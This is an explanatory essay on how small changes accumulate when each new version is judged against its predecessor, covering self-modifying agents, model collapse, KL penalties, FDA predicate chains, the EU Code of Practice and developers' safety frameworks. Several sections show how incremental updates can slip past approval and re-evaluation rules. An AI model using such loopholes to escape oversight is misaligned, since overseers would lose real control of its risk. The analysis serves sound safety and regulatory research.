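Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, describe a chain in which c is above 1. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the policy, or rule for acting, that it will use at the next step. It receives between 0 and 1 units of value per step, and a unit received k steps from now counts as γᵏ now, where γ is the discount factor. The most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ).

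Everitt and co-authors had proved that self-modification does no harm if the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek and colleagues replace this perfect agent with an ε-optimiser, whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. They require this only at the start. By step t, the expected loss compared with keeping the original policy can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an error worth ε at the start permits a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. Each further step multiplies the permitted loss by 1/γ, which is about 1.11 for γ = 0.9.

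Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so that the best possible discounted total is 10. Suppose the agent plans to act perfectly for 66 steps and then earn nothing from then on. Discounted to the start, this plan loses 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error ε. Measured from the switch, the loss is the full 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have to act perfectly for more than 900 steps before such a switch stayed within the permitted error, so agents that discount the future more heavily can deteriorate sooner.

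An agent that optimises perfectly does not deteriorate in this way, even if it has mistaken beliefs, a slightly wrong measure of value or the wrong discount factor. It avoids successors that look worse to it, and because its judgement is nearly right, its losses stay bounded. If its measure of value is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10 at any time.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that doing so doesn't directly raise or lower its reward, and that errors have a fixed upper limit instead of following a random pattern. The result matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does, because the loss never exceeds ε by the agent's own discounted measure.

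They also assume that no human can correct the agent, while Christiano's argument depends on such correction. The two results are therefore compatible, and Tětek and colleagues present theirs as a reason for more research on corrigibility. The remaining dispute is whether people would keep finding the important errors as agents change, as Christiano hopes and Gillen doubts.

### A judge that is itself updated

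Both accounts require a judge to decide whether a successor is good enough. If the judge never changes and accepts only versions within ε of v0, the comparison is anchored. This case is the recurrence with c = 0, because earlier drift does not affect the limit.

If the current version judges its successor, the standard has already drifted by d(n) from the original, so the limit becomes d(n+1) ≤ d(n) + ε. Drift can therefore reach nε after n updates, even if every version applies its standard perfectly. The check is also weakest for errors that successors inherit, because a version won't detect a fault it shares with its successor.

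Judges change when developers update them, as the essay-grading models in *LLM Judges as Raters* did. A person who relies on the current model to test and explain the next one is also partly an updated judge, even if their preferences stay the same. But an old judge that is kept unchanged may not be able to evaluate the work of much more capable successors.

### Training on a predecessor's outputs

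The most studied chains of language models are those in which each model learns from text written by the one before it. The decline that can follow is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers used OPT-125m, a small language model, and found that its errors added up, as Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* explains. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* describes an example with nine generations after the first, in which the last model was given a passage about church architecture and repeated a phrase about jackrabbits.

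*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies the process in a much simpler setting, where each "model" is a bell curve. The first model estimates the average of a real population from n samples. Each later model estimates the average from n samples that its predecessor generated. Every estimate adds a fresh random error, so the average follows a random walk. After T generations, the variance of the error is T/n, and the typical error grows like √T.

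A random walk sometimes moves back toward its starting point, and in this setting the second model is closer to the truth than the first about 35% of the time. But the variety in the models' outputs tends to disappear. Xu and colleagues also consider a chain that repeatedly estimates the spread of a bell curve whose average is known. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors multiply instead of adding, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With a fixed sample size, the probability that the variance is below any given positive level approaches 1 as the chain gets longer. The average squared error still goes to infinity, because the variance becomes very large in rare chains.

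Increasing the sample size with each generation can limit the error in the average. If the size doubles each time, the total variance stays below 2/n. Xu and colleagues show that doubling isn't necessary, but the size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Whether models trained only on synthetic (machine-generated) data collapse therefore depends on how much of it each generation uses, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes their collapse as inevitable.

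### Keeping the original data

Ever larger samples soon become expensive, so developers may prefer to keep real data in the training set. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes fully synthetic chains, where each model learns only from the previous model's output, from partially synthetic chains, which mix in real data.

The table compares figures for the twentieth model under several options for estimating the average of a population with a standard deviation of 1. The first model has 100 real samples and a typical error of 0.10. Xu and colleagues give the formula for the first two rows, and the other rows follow from the same simple setting.

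| Training data for each later model | Data used by the twentieth model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new synthetic samples | 100 samples | 0.45 |
| New synthetic samples, doubling each time | 52 million samples | 0.14 |
| 100 new synthetic samples, plus the original data with 10% of the weight | 200 samples | 0.23 |
| All earlier data, plus 100 new synthetic samples | 2,000 samples | 0.13 |
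| Real data only | 2,000 samples | 0.02 |

The third row is the recurrence with c = 0.9, because giving the original data a tenth of the weight removes a tenth of the drift away from the first model at each update. The fourth row resembles a shrinking budget, because the newest samples form a smaller share of the total as data accumulate, and the nth model moves by 1/n of the new error. The variances add up to the variance of the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65.

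In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in more realistic conditions. Collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing it. According to Xu and colleagues, the paper also proved that accumulation controls the error in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data.

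Other findings seem to contradict this. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work that found collapse even when real and synthetic data were mixed. It also describes an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

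Part of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) lists eight definitions, some of which conflict. If collapse means that errors grow without limit, the accumulating chain in the table does not collapse. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The chain does collapse by that definition, because its typical error is nearly six times that of a model trained on 2,000 real samples.

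The claim about 0.1% concerns how much a model gains from more data. If a fixed share of the training text comes from a flawed source, collecting more text reduces the random error but not the error from that source. A model could therefore stop improving without drifting further from v0. None of these definitions directly measures how much behaviour changes between the first and last models, though error that grew without limit would eventually imply a large change.

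### Penalties for moving away

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they reward it for good replies to prompts. They often subtract a penalty, usually based on the KL divergence, for moving away from a reference model. The choice of reference determines whether drift can accumulate over repeated rounds of training.

Let r(y) be the probability that the reference gives reply y, R(y) the reward for that reply and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the model w with the highest average reward minus β · D(w‖r). The best possible model has

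w(y) proportional to r(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

If v0 is the reference in every round and the reward stays the same, each round has the same solution, so further rounds change nothing. If the reference is instead the previous version, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R(y)/β), so n rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty of β/n.

Suppose v0 chooses between two replies with equal probability, only the first earns a reward of 1, and β = 10. If every round uses v0 as the reference, the probability of the rewarded reply rises to 0.525 and stays there. If each round uses the previous version instead, the probability is 0.525 after one round and 0.88 after twenty. In this second case, each version diverges from the previous one by at most 0.00125 nats, so the twenty divergences add up to at most 0.025 nats, but the final model diverges from v0 by about 0.33 nats.

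A fixed reference also penalises changes the developer wants. If the second round rewards something new, the optimal model depends only on v0 and the new reward, so the model loses its first-round gains unless the developer keeps rewarding them too. A penalty based on the previous version preserves those gains, but also preserves unwanted changes.

### Distance from the base model and forgetting

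Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) investigates whether a fine-tuned model's distance from its base model predicts how much it forgets.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a substantial amount. The researchers had not added a KL penalty, so the difference came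 from the training methods.

To find the cause, they used a much smaller network that could identify handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and counted any digit of the right parity as correct, so 2 and 4 were equally good answers for a picture of a 4. Many different models can therefore do the task perfectly, and they tested which of these forgot the least about clothing.

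The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence D(v0‖v), averaged over prompts from the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Total variation distance explained 80%, and the total change in the network's parameters explained only 34%. For the language models, the divergence from the base model explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this lower figure partly to noise in their estimates.

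Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers calculated to move the small network the least made it forget even less than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from where the model ends up.

Reinforcement learning tends to leave a model close to where it started because the model learns from its own replies. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Keeping only the correct replies and rescaling their probabilities gives 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original as measured by the divergence D(v‖v0), which here is 0.69 nats. If supervised examples always show the rarer correct answer, a model trained to match them reaches the same success rate but moves 2.30 nats.

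In this idealised case, a chain of updates moves the model no further from v0 than is needed to meet all the requirements. If a second update rules out some of the remaining replies in the same way, the result is the same as ruling out both sets at once. The final model is therefore the closest one to v0 that meets both requirements, and the divergences of the two updates add up exactly to its divergence from v0. Real training only approximates this process, and a later task may reward replies that an earlier update removed.

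Shenfeld and colleagues studied single rounds of fine-tuning from a base model, so their results don't establish how much ability a model has lost by its twentieth version. They also did not test the largest models, and they do not know why a larger shift on the new task harms older abilities. A developer who applied their measure, KL divergence, only between consecutive versions could be misled. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the first and last versions can exceed the sum of the divergences between consecutive ones.

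### Successive versions of language models

Measuring a single update can't show whether it adds to earlier losses or reverses them. Sheng and Lu counted lost answers for individual updates, such as Llama 3 to 3.1. To learn how losses accumulate, an evaluator would also have to compare a third version with the first on the same questions.

The essay-grading results cover a chain of two updates. Scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6, leaving version 4.6 between 0.03 and 0.10 below version 4. The sizes of the two changes add up to between 0.12 and 0.19, which is more than the net drop because the rise offset part of the fall. Two updates are too few to tell whether drift over longer chains would follow a random walk or settle into one direction.

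*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly with a later version fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data, breaking performance on school mathematics problems into separate skills. Its stated aim is for each model to improve on the one before. Comparing each skill with the base model can also show whether an overall gain comes with the loss of a skill the model had at the start.

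## Which earlier version approval rules use for comparison

How far a chain of updates can drift depends on the comparator, the earlier version that an approval rule compares each new version with. Rules also differ in how much change they permit, whether they count small changes together, and whether they add an absolute standard, a requirement that doesn't refer to any earlier version. Some rules use the comparison to decide whether a new version is acceptable, while others use it only to decide whether the version needs a full evaluation.

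### Substantial equivalence in US device law

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, though the law sets no general numerical margin for this comparison.

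The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device. A chain of such comparisons can lead back to a device that was already on sale in 1976, when Congress set up the system, and that nobody had to prove safe. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, and it need not be the newest device or the oldest. If nobody properly tested the predicate, equivalence shows only that the new device is about as good as one of unknown quality.

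In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket, and found 95 different devices in its ancestry. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010.

The ancestry can branch because a manufacturer may claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices. Each part of a new hip implant might match a part that worked well in some earlier implant, even if no earlier implant combined those parts. How two metal surfaces wear against each other depends on the combination, so comparing the parts separately could miss a fault.

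Some predicates in these chains are themselves poor standards for comparison. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many 510(k) predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer in use because of poor results. Infection Control Today reports that even a voluntarily recalled device can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found it misbranded or misrepresented.

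RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the FDA had cleared a device "that was never shown to be safe and effective". The ASR's high revision rate (repeat surgery on the implant) became evident after nine months in an Australian registry of joint replacements, and later got much worse. The registry compared the ASR with all other conventional total hip replacements, so the manufacturer's choice of predicate did not affect the comparison. But a registry can detect a bad implant only after patients have received it. In May 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed after sale, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

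This case doesn't show how often long chains produce bad devices, because the researchers traced an implant already known to have failed. A safe hip implant might have just as many predecessors.

Medical software that uses AI relies on predicates too. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had direct predicates without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. If one program measures an organ and its successor looks for tumours, they share no task on which their error rates could be compared.

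### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer that often retrains its software would need many new submissions under the ordinary rules. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which allows a manufacturer to make specified changes without a new submission. The law gave a legal basis to the kind of advance agreement the FDA had proposed in 2019.

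According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the guidance covers the 510(k) route, premarket approval (the stricter route for high-risk devices), and De Novo (for new kinds of device with no predicate).

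Section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* allows a plan on the 510(k) route only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance requirements for the changed versions. A minimum accuracy, for example, would be an absolute standard.

How far performance can drift under a plan depends on the plan's exact wording. Healthcare Dive describes an FDA example of intensive care software that warns staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while "maintaining or increasing its sensitivity". Suppose the cleared version detects 92% of emergencies, and the plan counts a loss of up to one percentage point as maintaining sensitivity. If each new version is compared with the one before it, five rounds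 of retraining could lower sensitivity to 87%, whereas comparing every version with the cleared one would keep sensitivity at 91% or higher.

By law, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore can't claim equivalence to a version that the FDA has never reviewed.

The version used for comparison can still change after a new review. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) quotes the FDA as explaining that a modified device becomes an eligible predicate once the agency clears it in a later 510(k) submission. Suppose a manufacturer updates v0 five times under a plan and then submits v5 for clearance with v0 as its predicate. The submission must compare v5 with v0 rather than v4. If the FDA clears v5, later devices can use it as their predicate.

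Drift can then accumulate across clearances rather than individual updates. If each review in this example allowed a one-point loss, performance over twenty updates, with a review after every fifth, could fall four points by the last review, compared with twenty points if each update allowed a one-point loss. Between reviews, only the plan limits how far performance can fall.

### Similarity in the EU's Code of Practice

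The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out a voluntary way to meet those duties. They drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

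Under the Code, a provider identifies and evaluates a model's systemic risks and proceeds only if they are acceptable. The provider sets the criteria for acceptability, which for major risks must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The provider must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. This standard is absolute in that a model must meet it however closely it resembles an earlier one.

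The comparison affects how much outside scrutiny a model receives. If the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a given risk, the provider can skip independent external evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model meets that standard for every identified risk, the provider may also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report, the document that explains its risk assessment to the EU's AI Office.

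To qualify for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

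The comparison of scores is one-sided because higher capability can mean higher risk, but the two allowances for small increases let scores drift upwards over a chain of updates. Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a provider treats a two-point rise as minor. A new model scoring 42% could qualify. If that model became the reference, one scoring 44% could also qualify, and after ten such updates the score could reach 60%. The provider would probably not call a rise from 40% to 60% minor if it compared those two models directly.

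### Whether a similar model can become the next reference

Under the Code, a provider may use a model as a safe reference model if the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, the model must have gone through the full risk assessment, the provider must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

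The first option resembles the treatment of devices on sale before 1976. A model can serve as a reference without undergoing the Code's assessment, so a later model can inherit a favourable status that depends partly on when the first model was released.

The Code has no explicit rule on whether a model accepted for its similarity to an earlier model can be the reference for the next one. One could argue that it can, because the Code exempts such a model from external evaluation, and a model that meets every requirement that applies to it has completed the full assessment. Under the Code, providers also need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

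Wording elsewhere in the Code favours a stricter reading. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the model that relied on it. This implies that a model accepted by similarity may not have had the full assessment. Under the Code, readers should also interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which is another reason not to let exemptions build on one another.

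On the stricter reading, any number of similar models can rely on one reference model, but each must resemble it directly. The reference stays the same until the provider fully assesses a new one. On the looser reading, each accepted model can become the reference for the next. The AI Office could settle this by requiring every reference model to have been externally evaluated, though that would also exclude models that qualify only because of their release date.

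Under a separate rule, the provider of a model already on the market must update the Model Report if it has good reason to believe that something has materially weakened the case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can be grounds for an update. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

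Under the Code, providers compare a model with the case made in its last Model Report, so small changes should count together. A provider that instead asked whether each change was material on its own could miss a large cumulative change. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a new report every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions. One exception applies if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, so the comparison is again with the last reported state rather than the previous update.

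### When developers evaluate an update again

Developers' own frameworks use comparison mainly to decide when to retest a model. A Future of Life Institute review (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025).

Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. The new model needed its own comprehensive assessment if effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms.

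The comparator stayed the same between assessments, so small increases accumulated. If four successive models each increased effective compute by a factor of 1.5, the total increase would be 1.5⁴, or about fivefold. The fourth model would trigger an assessment, although each step was well below the fourfold increase required. The rule didn't limit total growth, because the comparator changed after each assessment. But the assessment measured the model against fixed capability thresholds, so a model couldn't pass just by resembling its predecessor.

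This trigger could miss a change in a model's willingness to carry out harmful requests. Effective compute roughly indicates what a model can do, and it could stay the same when that willingness changes. The six-month limit might catch such a change, but possibly only after several updates.

Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version is built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, April 2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses when its safeguards fall short therefore depends partly on how its models compare with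 other companies' models.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to evaluate every frontier model it plans to release. A smaller update needs evaluation if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Whether a series of small gains adds up to such an increase depends on which earlier model OpenAI uses for comparison. The evaluation uses two absolute thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

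| Rule | Comparator | Permitted difference | Do small changes count together? | Absolute standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A predicate chosen by the manufacturer | No new kinds of safety question; as safe and effective | Only those since the predicate | Generally no |
| US change control plan | Depends on the plan; the cleared version at the next 510(k) review | Changes specified in the plan | Depends on the plan; yes at the next review | Only if the plan includes one |
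| EU Code, similar models | A safe reference model | Negligible rise in scores; no material rise in risk | Yes, unless similar models can become references | Yes |
| EU Code, updates | The safety case in the last Model Report | Anything short of a material change | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | The last comprehensively assessed model | Under a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of improvements | Yes | Yes |
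| OpenAI, version 2, smaller updates | An earlier model | No unexpectedly significant gain in capability | Depends on the earlier model used | Yes |

### The case for comparing with the last version

A neighbour comparison helps users decide whether to replace the version they have now, which is the choice they usually face. A hospital deciding whether to install an update gains little from knowing that the update beats a version the hospital stopped using five years ago. The original version may also have no score on the tasks that matter. If v0 could not browse the web, comparing a later model with it does not show whether the later model browses safely.

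Comparing a new version with the one just before it can also cost less. To compare a new artificial hip with one from decades ago, researchers might have to give patients an implant that surgeons have abandoned. That would make small changes very expensive to approve, and some useful ones might never reach patients.

The cost argument is weaker for language models, because a developer can save each version's replies to a fixed set of prompts. A chain of 20 updates has 21 versions and 210 pairs. Once the replies are saved, comparing every pair requires little more than scoring and arithmetic. But saved replies don't cover new prompts, and a developer that no longer runs v0 can't collect new replies from it. Tests that need human participants also remain expensive.

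Neighbour comparison also leaves more room for improvement. An anchored rule that allows a change of at most one point in either direction would keep every later version's score within one point of v0's. A one-sided anchored rule allows any improvement but, like the Baseline policy in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, doesn't protect gains made after v0. Neighbour comparison protects those gains better but lets small losses accumulate.

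### Anchors and absolute requirements

Comparing every update with the same earlier version, v0, prevents small changes from adding up in whatever the comparison measures. But if v0 was unsafe, staying close to it keeps the model unsafe. This problem affects old devices that nobody tested and AI models that can serve as references because of their release date. A full assessment of v0 would help, but parts of it would need to be repeated as new uses and risks appeared.

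An absolute requirement doesn't depend on the original device being good. Redberg, the senior author of the hip study, argues that high-risk devices should go through randomised clinical trials, which would test the device on patients instead of inferring its safety from a predicate. She warns, in comments reported by UCSF (2013), that even premarket approval doesn't always require such trials.

A randomised trial usually still has a comparator, so bio-creep can return if each non-inferiority trial compares the new device with the last approved one. Regulators could prevent this by also requiring a minimum benefit.

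For a language model, a developer might require a refusal rate of at least 95% on a fixed set of harmful requests. If v0 refuses 98%, no chain of approved updates can lose more than three points, apart from measurement error, but a single update could lose all three. Adding a neighbour comparison with a one-point limit would spread that loss over at least three updates, giving the developer more time to notice it.

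The developer could also raise the minimum after each improvement, but measured scores contain random error. Suppose a model's true refusal rate stays at 97% and each test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent results will be about 0.9 points too high on average. A minimum based on that result would reject later versions that are no worse than the current one.

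Absolute standards can also change. A developer that revises its thresholds, or the consequences of crossing them, can create a chain of policies, each close to the last. The Code requires providers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to record how and why they change them. These records describe each revision relative to the one before. A reader would have to compare the current framework with the first to find out how far the standard has moved overall.
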